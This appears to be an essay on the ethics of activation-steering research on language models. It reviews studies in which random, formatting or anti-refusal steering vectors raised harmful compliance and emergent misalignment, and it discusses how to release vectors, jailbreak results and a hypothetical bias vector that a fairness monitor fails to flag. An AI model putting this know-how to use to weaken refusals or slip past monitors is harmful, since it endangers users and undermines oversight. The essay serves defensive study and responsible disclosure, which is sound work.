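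The next comparison is with random directions of the same size. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines which controls are needed to credit a direction's label, since a change in output isn't enough. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the share of outputs in a category called "social" by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and 7.81 at another. The chosen direction had a much larger effect. At the weaker of these strengths, the share was 23.70 points higher with the chosen direction added than with the random direction, and 17.78 points lower with the chosen direction subtracted. One random direction is too few, so a bias study should use several and report how much bias each one produces. If they change a model's choices as much as the chosen direction does, the disturbance itself probably caused those choices.

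Researchers should also compare steered and unsteered answers to questions that the model is willing to answer. Himelstein and colleagues already had the material for this, since several of their models answered most of the questions without steering. If steering left those answers unchanged, researchers would have more reason to trust the steered answers to questions the models had refused. The comparison would also justify steering a model that already answers, which is otherwise hard to defend. The questions a model refuses may differ in kind from those it answers, so agreement on the latter would support the method but not prove it.

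Varying the strength of steering can also help show whether a bias was already in the model. If steering reveals a preference by weakening refusal, the preference should appear as soon as the model begins to answer and change little as the steering gets stronger. A bias that keeps growing with strength is more likely to come from the steering itself. Researchers should set the range of strengths in advance, using tests of general ability and the intended effect. They should also follow Grant and colleagues' advice to report how far the activations have moved and to try the steering in different contexts.

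These controls can establish that a model has a preference when forced to choose. To claim that it discriminates, researchers must compare the steered choices with what the unsteered model does in a task it accepts, such as ranking job applications with ties allowed. They would need to do this for several models to see whether those with stronger induced preferences also treat applicants more unequally. Until someone has made that comparison, researchers studying induced bias should claim only a forced-choice preference, and an ethics panel should weigh the harmful outputs of their study against that smaller finding.

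## Whether avoiding harmful directions is enough

*AmbiSteer* promises not to seek harmful behaviours, but this protects people only if researchers can tell in advance which interventions are harmful. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they often can't, because steering models towards something innocuous, or towards nothing in particular, made them answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused.

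### Innocuous steering, harmful answers

Steering a model with a random direction can make it comply with harmful requests, even though the direction represents no concept and so can't be called harmful. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2025) steered three open-weight models with 1,000 random directions each and tested them on 100 harmful requests, all of which the unsteered models refused. In the revised version, random steering raised the harmful compliance rate from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request; the first version reported 2% to 27%. Averaged over all the requests, the revised rate was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

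Features from a sparse autoencoder produced harmful answers about as often as random directions did, at an average rate of 4.6% on Llama. Of 1,000 features, 817 produced at least one harmful answer. A high count is expected even at this low rate, since if every feature had a 4.6% chance with every request, about 99% of them would produce at least one harmful answer in 100 requests. The scatter of harmful answers is more troubling, because even the most harmful feature worked on only 35 requests, and a feature's success with one kind of request poorly predicted its success with others. Researchers therefore can't find the dangerous features by trying each one on a few requests.

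The labels were also no guide to which features were dangerous, because the most damaging ones stood for harmless things such as a type of verb. Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content from its hosted tool, but Korznikov and colleagues used the company's public interface at the default settings and got harmful answers by strengthening a feature with a harmless-sounding label.

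Developers who steer a model to make it more useful can cause the same problem. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards answering in JSON, a standard data format, and separately towards refusing fewer harmless requests. They then measured how often the models complied with 400 harmful requests, asked directly without any jailbreak.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered towards JSON | Steered towards compliance |
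|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 20.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.2% | 15.5% | 25.5% |

The JSON results are more surprising, because a data format has nothing to do with safety, whereas a developer who steers against refusal should expect to lose some refusals that matter. The conference version of *Steering Externalities*, presented at ICML in 2026, extends the claim to steering for truthfulness and reasoning. Its abstract is also a little more cautious than the preprint's. It states that benign steering "can erode" a model's safety margin, while the preprint stated that it does so systematically.

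Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for nine traits on six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering Qwen 2.5 14B towards "self-awareness" raised its harmful compliance rate from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when the requests also contained a simple jailbreak. The rise to 42% was exceptional. Without a jailbreak, steering typically changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points, and the average change for this model, up or down, was about 3 points.

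A trait's name was a poor guide to the effect of steering towards it. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made models refuse harmful requests more often, and it made the Qwen models refuse harmless ones more often as well. The vector for that trait may do harm in other ways, but a rule against harmful directions would forbid it while allowing the self-awareness vector.

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one subject can make it misbehave in others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) reported producing this effect with steering alone. A direction derived from training on insecure code made Qwen 3.5 27B give harmful answers in all 16 categories of request they tested, from malware to financial advice. On one of their two sets of requests, the share of coherent harmful answers rose from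 0% to 35%.

This is weaker evidence that innocent steering is dangerous, because the training examples were themselves bad. Directions derived from training on secure code had no comparable effect. The models were also answering harmful requests rather than offering harmful content unasked. But the result means that a researcher who checked only the steered model's code could miss changes in its advice about people's savings.

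### Overlap with refusal

Li and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to geometry. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that makes refusal more likely when the activations are moved along it and less likely when they are moved against it. A vector for some other trait may point partly against that direction. In the earlier example with two numbers, suppose refusal depended only on the second number. The formality vector (0.6, −0.8) with α = 2 lowers that number by 1.6, so making the text more formal would also weaken refusal, although nobody chose the vector for that purpose.

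At first sight, the measurements fit this explanation well. Under one kind of jailbreak, overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how the nine vectors changed the compliance rate in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B.

A correlation across nine vectors could have other causes, so Li and colleagues also removed the overlap. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

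v⊥ = v − (v · r) r

In the example, r is (0, 1), and the correction leaves (0.6, 0), which no longer affects the second number. If vectors affected refusal only through their overlap with r, corrected vectors should not affect it. In the real models, the correction reduced the average effect on harmful compliance by only 11% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers may rebuild the part the correction removed. If either is true, a looser version of the overlap explanation could still hold, but checking a vector against a single refusal direction would not be enough to show that it is safe.

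Other results fit the explanation less well. Korznikov and colleagues compared their 30 most damaging features with a refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, so the features barely overlapped with the refusal direction.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changed others, using a list of 67 behaviours and three open-weight models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a side effect. The similarity of two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects, and similarity to the refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusal. One reason is that the similarity between two directions is a single value, while the side effect can depend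 on which behaviour is steered. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Both teams tested Qwen 2.5 7B, so a difference between models can't fully explain why they disagree about refusal. The difference in their requests may explain more. Li and colleagues used plainly harmful requests, while Ong and colleagues used ordinary and borderline ones, many of which a model should answer.

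Xiong and colleagues propose a different cause. Whether a model refuses often depends on the first few words of its reply. A JSON reply opens with a bracket instead of an apology, and a model that has begun to answer tends to continue. Consistent with this, steering changed the models' predictions most at the first few tokens. They also found that steering moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional projection, about 61% crossed the line between the two groups under compliance steering and 58% under JSON steering. But compliance steering produced more harmful answers than JSON steering in every model, so crossing that line can't be the only factor.

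### How far the results carry

All of these studies used open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Outsiders can't usually steer the leading commercial models, so only their developers could find out whether the same thing happens in them.

The rates also depend on automatic judges. Korznikov and colleagues checked 100 answers that their judge had marked as harmful and agreed with 94 of the verdicts. This suggests that false alarms explain little of the increase, but it doesn't measure how many harmful answers the judge missed. Li and colleagues and Cao and colleagues used the same small OpenAI model as a judge, so the two studies may share its errors. *Where Steering Signals Come From* warns that such judges can introduce systematic errors and treats its own scores as comparisons under a fixed judge. Reading these studies as comparisons is also safest, because an overly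 strict judge would inflate the rates both with and without steering and would not easily turn 2% into 38.5%.

The effects vary widely between models. On one set of harmful requests, the direction derived from insecure code raised the rate from about 3% to 11% in Gemma 3 12B and from about 2% to 58% in Qwen 2.5 32B. In Ong and colleagues' study, random directions changed the average score by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. This doesn't necessarily contradict *The Rogue Scalpel*, because rare failures may barely change an average. If random steering raised 4% of the answers in one of the study's six sets of prompts by one point and changed nothing else, the overall average would also rise by about 0.007.

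### A duty to test for side effects

A rule about aims would have allowed the random directions, the JSON vector and the vector for self-awareness. It therefore needs a second rule, that anyone who steers a model other people will use should test what else the steering has changed. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers treat a steering vector like a software patch, testing the model with and without it before release and again whenever they change the vector, the layer or the strength.

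A quick check is not enough. If a steered model answers a share p of harmful requests, the chance that a test with n varied requests finds nothing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

At the 4.6% rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a test with ten requests would miss the problem 62% of the time, while a test with 100 would miss it less than 1% of the time. A developer needs about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of detecting a 1% rate. Rewording ten requests thirty times each would not be an adequate substitute, because the failures in *The Rogue Scalpel* depended heavily on the request.

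Developers also can't rely on tests of general ability to detect changes in safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) examined using persona vectors during fine-tuning to prevent bad traits. Within any series of settings, scores on a standard knowledge test moved by at most 2.1 points, yet steering with a hallucination vector cut Qwen 2.5 7B's harmful compliance rate from 72.3% to 4.4%. This side effect was an improvement, and it may mostly have undone damage from the fine-tuning data, but the knowledge test would not have revealed a change for the worse either.

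One safety test may not be enough either. Tang and colleagues found that, with the sycophancy vector, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one safety test and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. In every model, at least two of the three tests showed changes in opposite directions. Each result came from a single run, so chance may explain some of the smaller discrepancies.

A low rate of harmful answers can also be misleading if nobody checks whether the answers make sense. At the strongest setting in one of Cao and colleagues' tests, the rate fell to 0%, but only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent. A model can appear safe because it refuses too much. *PatchBench* (2026) uses steering towards refusal as a comparison method because it makes models refuse many harmful requests but noticeably worsens their answers to harmless ones.

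The test should resemble the intended use. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that a steering strength chosen in single-turn chat can be badly wrong once the model works as an agent, taking several steps towards a goal. A developer who tests a chatbot and then gives it tools would have to test it again.

How much testing the duty requires should depend on who could be harmed. If a researcher steers a model on an isolated computer and deletes the answers, nobody is exposed if the model accidentally stops refusing harmful requests, so the researcher may need to do little more than warn others that the vector is untested. A company that steers a model for a million users needs to run the full set of tests.

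### Intended and foreseeable harm

Someone who favours a rule about intention can reply that accidental harm is still morally different from intended harm. We blame a poisoner more than a restaurant owner who serves bad oysters, and the doctrine of double effect depends on a similar distinction. The distinction also matters in practice, because a person who wants hateful text will raise the steering strength until it appears, while a developer who wants JSON would welcome a setting that leaves refusals intact. The first person is more dangerous even if both have caused the same harm so far.

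This is a good reason to keep the rule about intention, but the other rule is still needed, just as the restaurant owner still has to check the oysters. Suppose a model receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. At Llama 3 8B's unsteered rate of 2%, it would give 20 harmful answers, and at the 20% rate with JSON steering it would give 200. The developer may only have wanted tidy data, but that doesn't help someone who receives a fraudulent email. An experimenter who deliberately induces 200 hateful sentences and deletes them unread may have harmed no one, even though the aim sounds worse.

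The reply also assumes that the harm was a real accident. Before these studies, a developer could reasonably have believed that a formatting vector was harmless. That belief is now much harder to defend, and a developer who avoids testing to stay ignorant has no excuse. Without steering the model, Ong and colleagues could forecast whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and they were right in 68% to 78% of the cases they flagged. Such forecasts can help a developer decide what to test first, but they are wrong too often, at least a fifth of the time, to replace testing.

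Korznikov and colleagues consider comprehensive screening practically infeasible, since a vector may fail on a request that nobody thought to try. Researchers can't have a duty to find every failure, but they can still be expected to do the screening that is feasible. We expect a drug company to run trials even though it can't discover every side effect before selling a drug.

Once a test has found that a model has become less safe, the developer can foresee the harm and, if they release the model anyway, must show that the benefit justifies it. Compliance steering reduced Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but it raised the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests by 36.5 percentage points. It is hard to think of a product for which that benefit would justify the added harm.

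The strict reading, on which researchers must not induce harmful output at all, is hard to reconcile with testing. To check for side effects, testers give a steered model harmful requests, and whenever it complies, they have induced a harmful answer. They can't always avoid this by stopping each answer after a few words, because some steered models in *The Rogue Scalpel* opened with a disclaimer and then complied. A defender of the strict reading could say that testers hope for refusals and merely foresee the harmful answers. That seems right, but this defence allows people to knowingly produce harmful text in order to protect users. It also makes testers similar to the bias auditor who weakens a model's refusals, records which group it chooses, and would be glad to find that it chooses all groups equally often.

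## What to publish and what to withhold

Researchers who test a steered model for side effects by measuring how often it answers harmful requests must decide which of the answers, prompts, code and steering vectors to release. Goyal and Daumé (2026) faced this decision in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* over vectors with a benign purpose. They steered four open-weight models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The steered models were mostly about as safe as before on ordinary harmful requests, but all four became less safe when the requests included a jailbreak. On a scale where 1 is safest, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the steering method.

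Developers need to know this, because a test with ordinary harmful requests would have missed most of the damage. But the vectors would also help anyone trying to jailbreak the models.

### What each part of a study gives away

The finding itself is usually the safest part to publish. For example, a report that steering a model against needless refusals can make jailbreaks easier gives developers a reason to test their models. It also gives an idea to people who want to misuse a model, but they still have to carry it out.

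Aggregate scores let other researchers judge how serious a problem is and compare methods. Attackers can also use them to identify the weakest models and methods, though this is a small advantage compared with having the method itself. But Goyal and Daumé combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests in each of their jailbreak tests, so a reader who sees only the average can't tell whether a few jailbreaks caused most of the failures. Researchers could show this safely by breaking down the results by jailbreak and identifying each one only by a number. They should also report how many answers made sense and how often people agreed with the automatic judge.

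Example outputs let readers check the judge for themselves. Hateful text is easy to find elsewhere, so the main reason to withhold it is the harm to the people it describes. Working instructions for a weapon are dangerous because someone could use them. In both cases, a redacted example or a one-sentence description is usually enough to show what went wrong.

Some prompts are safer to publish than others. Neutral questions about job applicants help auditors but not attackers, while a working jailbreak helps both. Researchers may also want to keep some harmless test questions private, because developers could train a model on published ones and a good score would then mean less.

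Other researchers need the code most when they repeat a study. Publishing the code that scores answers and runs the controls adds little to the risk of misuse, but the code that computes and applies a vector can serve any purpose, depending on the examples someone feeds into it.

Publishing a steering vector, along with the layer and strength at which it works, lets other researchers check the result exactly, but it also lets anyone with the same model use the intervention immediately.

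### What authors say they do

The ethics statements of five papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much release practices vary. These are examples, not a survey, and a paper that states no limit on release may still have withheld material.

| Work | Stated limits | What it shares or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Daumé | Withhold settings that could weaken safeguards; print no example outputs | Share code; report aggregate safety scores |
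| *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* | Redacts potentially harmful parts of examples | Recommends safeguards that process outputs after generation |
| *Steering by Influence* | Uses toxic outputs only for evaluation | Shares all code |
| *Where Steering Signals Come From* | None on release | Recommends safety checks and tests for unintended changes |
| Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* | None on release | Recommend securing model weights and access to activations |

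More dangerous experiments don't always come with stricter statements. Bas and Novak steered a model towards deception, manipulation and power seeking, among other behaviours, and warned that an attacker could do the same, but they set no limit on release. *Information-Theoretic Design* steered models towards safer answers, yet redacted its example.

Goyal and Daumé's policy is the most detailed of the five, but it shows how little a restriction can achieve. Their code and data are public, and a few hundred examples are enough to compute a vector like theirs. A competent attacker without the withheld settings therefore needs only a short computation and a search for a strength that works. Withholding them does more to stop people who would download a finished file but wouldn't run the experiment.

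*AmbiSteer*, by contrast, had no harmful vectors to withhold, and the red-teaming study made its raw outputs available only on request.

### When the methods are already public

Under the marginal-risk argument, a publication should be judged only by the harm it adds. If anyone can already make a model write abuse, another paper on how to do so changes little. Himelstein and colleagues relied on this argument when they said their approach introduced no new security risks. Goyal and Daumé accepted its premise because their models and methods were already public, but they still withheld their settings.

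The risk of publishing a steering vector should be compared with that of the easiest method already available, which is often an ordinary prompt. Bas and Novak asked Llama 3.1 8B to play various characters and compared the results with steering. For misaligned behaviours, steering scored 71.3 out of 100 on average and prompting scored 69.4. Across all 50 behaviours they studied, steering also cut the coherence of the answers from about 88 to 49.3. On these averages, a misuser would gain almost nothing from a vector, but dangerous cases can differ greatly from the average. For hallucination, steering beat prompting by more than 60 points.

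The argument that steering is already public is weaker when a paper improves the method. *Where Steering Signals Come From* changed only how the researchers collected the activations for a vector. For one way of computing vectors, this raised the success rate in Gemma 2 9B from 60.1% with an ordinary contrast to 86.3%. The targets were mostly harmless, such as mentioning coffee or using emojis, and the researchers counted the best setting for each, so the gain might be smaller for abuse. Still, the argument would not justify releasing a similar improvement for hateful text.

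The case for publishing is weaker when a paper reports the results of a large search. *The Rogue Scalpel* tested 1,000 features on 100 harmful requests, which meant checking 100,000 answers. Someone who wanted the most damaging features could repeat that work, but a ranked list would make it unnecessary. Such features transfer poorly to new kinds of request, but publishing the list would still add more risk than saying that they exist, which is all most readers need to know.

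Small additions also accumulate. If ten papers each make some kind of misuse 10% easier, together they make it about 2.6 times as easy (1.1¹⁰), although each author could truthfully say that their own paper made little difference.

People who want to release something should have to show that it adds little risk, because they know what it does and can easily test the claim. They could give a colleague the draft paper without the vector and ask the colleague to reproduce the effect from public material. If that takes an afternoon, withholding the vector would delay a competent attacker by about that long, but if it takes three months, releasing the vector would add substantially to what is public. This burden is reasonable for a file that few honest readers need, but not for a finding stated in general terms, because a ban on anything not proven safe would keep warnings from the people who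 need them.

### Reversing a safe vector

According to the sign argument, researchers who publish a vector that reduces bias often can't withhold the one that increases it, because both are the same list of numbers, multiplied by a positive strength in one case and a negative strength in the other.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides broad evidence that steering vectors work in both directions. The researchers built vectors for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 models and measured how steering changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the steering strength, with positive values raising the concern and negative values lowering it. But the researchers had chosen the layer that gave the clearest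 response in each case. Questionnaire ratings are also much easier to shift than a model's willingness to write abuse.

A steering vector may also have a stronger effect in one direction than the other. Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector had a larger effect when they added it than when they subtracted it. Raj chose a separate strength for each direction of every behaviour, partly because steering one way may damage a model's other abilities more than steering the other way. A vector that greatly reduces bias could therefore be poor at increasing it.

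Some interventions can't be undone by flipping a sign. The method in *Steering by Influence* multiplies each number in an activation by one value and adds another. For example, a rule that halves a number and adds 1 turns 4 into 3, a change of −1. Applied to 3, the same rule makes a change of −0.5, so reversing the sign gives 3.5, not 4. This offers very little protection against misuse, because the researchers fitted the method to two sets of comments, one toxic and one non-toxic. Anyone with the code could swap the sets and fit a rule that makes a model more toxic.

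Withholding only the harmful version of a vector protects little, because anyone who has the protective version can reverse its sign. It doesn't follow that researchers should publish both. They should treat the vector and its opposite as one object and ask whether the protective use justifies releasing it. Before publishing a protective vector, they may also need to test it with the sign reversed, which means inducing some of the harmful output they hope to prevent. A company that hosts the model can instead offer customers the protective direction and block negative strengths.

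Even the protective direction may not be safe. Goyal and Daumé's vectors weakened the models' resistance to jailbreaks without anyone reversing them.

### Secrecy and replication

A claim that a model is biased can damage its developer's reputation or lead an employer to stop using the model, so others need to be able to check it. An intervention can also create the bias it appears to reveal. If researchers withhold the steering vector, the outputs and the code, a critic can't compare the vector with random directions or find out whether the model was just choosing answer A regardless of what it said.

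A written description of the method may not be enough for others to check a result. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, success averaged 19.8% with the worst source of activations and 47.6% with the best, although the rest of the procedure stayed the same. A critic who rebuilt a vector from a vague description and found no bias wouldn't know whether the original claim was false or the new vector was worse. The original researchers could also dismiss any failed replication by blaming the new vector.

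Much of the evidence is harmless enough to publish in full. If a model has to choose between applicant A and applicant B, the record of its choices is a list of letters. Researchers can release every choice, the neutral questions and the results of every control, and critics can recalculate the bias from them. Free text is harder to share, which is another reason to design studies around short answers.

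Access on request is a reasonable compromise for the vector itself. Applicants would explain their research question, agree not to share the file, and say where they will keep it. But authors may ignore requests, leave the field or turn down their critics, and people without a university post may find it hard to qualify. A university or an independent institute would handle requests better than the authors. It could publish its criteria, its deadline for replying and the number of requests it refuses.

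Critics often don't need the file. The institute could run their tests on its own computer and return only the scores. The authors can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. A critic who later gets access can confirm that the file contains the vector used in the paper. Best of all, an independent team could repeat the main result before publication and put its name to the outcome.

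### Notice to developers and staged release

Researchers can also tell the developer before they tell the public. This is an established custom in software security, where Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

Notifying the developer before publication works imperfectly for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. It still gives the developer time to check the finding, warn businesses that use the model and improve the next version. It also gives the researchers a chance to learn that they made a mistake. A developer with a commercial interest in silence may keep asking for more time, so the researchers should set the publication date at the start and change it only for a stated reason. They should wait less time if the unsteered model is already treating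 people unfairly, since every week of delay prolongs the harm.

Staged release spreads publication over several steps. For example, researchers might publish the finding and scores first, the code later, and the vector last or never. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way, starting with a small version in February 2019 and finishing with the full one in November. In August, two researchers at Brown University published their own version, about the same size as the full model. A delay is useful only until someone else repeats the work, and only if people use the time. For a steering vector, they could train a monitor to detect it or test whether it works on other models.

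### What conferences require

Conferences mostly let authors decide what to release but require them to explain their decisions. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack its checklist, which in 2024 asked whether authors had described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and separately whether they had provided open access to their code and data. Authors could answer "no" to either question if they gave a reason, so the rules did not force anyone to publish a dangerous steering vector. An author could also overlook the question about safeguards because a steering vector is not quite a dataset or a model.

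ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, required a broader impact statement in 2024, but its template included a stock sentence for authors who thought no consequence needed highlighting. Authors could therefore meet the requirement without considering who might use their vector.

Little public evidence shows how strictly reviewers enforce these requirements. AAAI published *Silenced Biases* without the ethics statement that appears in the longer version, which suggests that a paper can pass review without defending its method in the main text. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* reserves the right to reject unethical submissions, but this policy doesn't show how often editors do so.

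Enforcement may also come too late. Many authors post a paper and its code online before the reviewers reach a decision, and rejecting the paper doesn't remove the copies others have made. Conferences could deal with this by asking at submission which materials are already public and which the authors are withholding. Reviewers could then examine the withheld files in confidence, so that withholding a vector wouldn't make a paper harder to assess.

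### A vector that increases religious bias

Suppose a team has built a steering vector that makes an open-weight model more likely to reject job applicants from a religious minority. The team wanted to know whether a commercial fairness monitor would detect the bias, and it had met the conditions for running the study. Without the vector, the model rejects 30% of both the minority applicants and equally qualified others. With the vector, it rejects 55% of the minority applicants and still 30% of the others, and the monitor does not flag the difference.

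The team should publish the finding, because employers may be relying on the monitor. It should first notify the monitor's maker and the model's developer, and give them a fixed publication date 90 days away. Unlike the developer, the maker can repair its product for every customer in that time.

The paper should give all four rejection rates, the results for several random directions and the sample sizes. It should also state prominently that the unsteered model treated the two groups alike, because readers could otherwise take the 55% as evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour. The team need not name the religion in this case, because the vector created the gap and the name would mainly show which group the team had chosen to target. If the unsteered model had rejected minority applicants more often, the team should name the religion, because its members would need to know.

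The team has no reason to print the model's explanations for its rejections. It can release the applications and the questions, which are neutral, along with the model's yes-or-no decisions. If the pairs of statements it used to compute the vector contain insults, it should withhold them and describe them in general terms.

The team should release the code for scoring the decisions and running the controls. It can also release the steering code if that code uses an ordinary method that others have already published. The released version can run on a harmless example, such as a preference for applicants who play chess, with the steering strength at zero until the user changes it. This default prevents accidents, though it won't stop an attacker, and the example lets others check that the software works. If the team has invented a much stronger method, it should withhold the steering code too,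 at least until the company has had time to improve its monitor.

The team should withhold the vector, the layer and the strength. An outsider may be able to rebuild them, but few readers need them. An independent institute can hold them in a file for those who do, and the paper can include the file's hash.

The hardest decision is whether to release the same vector with its sign reversed, which the team may want to offer as a tool for making models fairer to the minority. Releasing it would also release the harmful vector, because anyone could reverse the sign again. The team should compare the tool with a written instruction to be fair, which wouldn't help an attacker. In Siddique and colleagues' tests, such an instruction gave about 70% of the benefit of steering. If the team finds something similar, it should recommend the instruction and keep the vector private.
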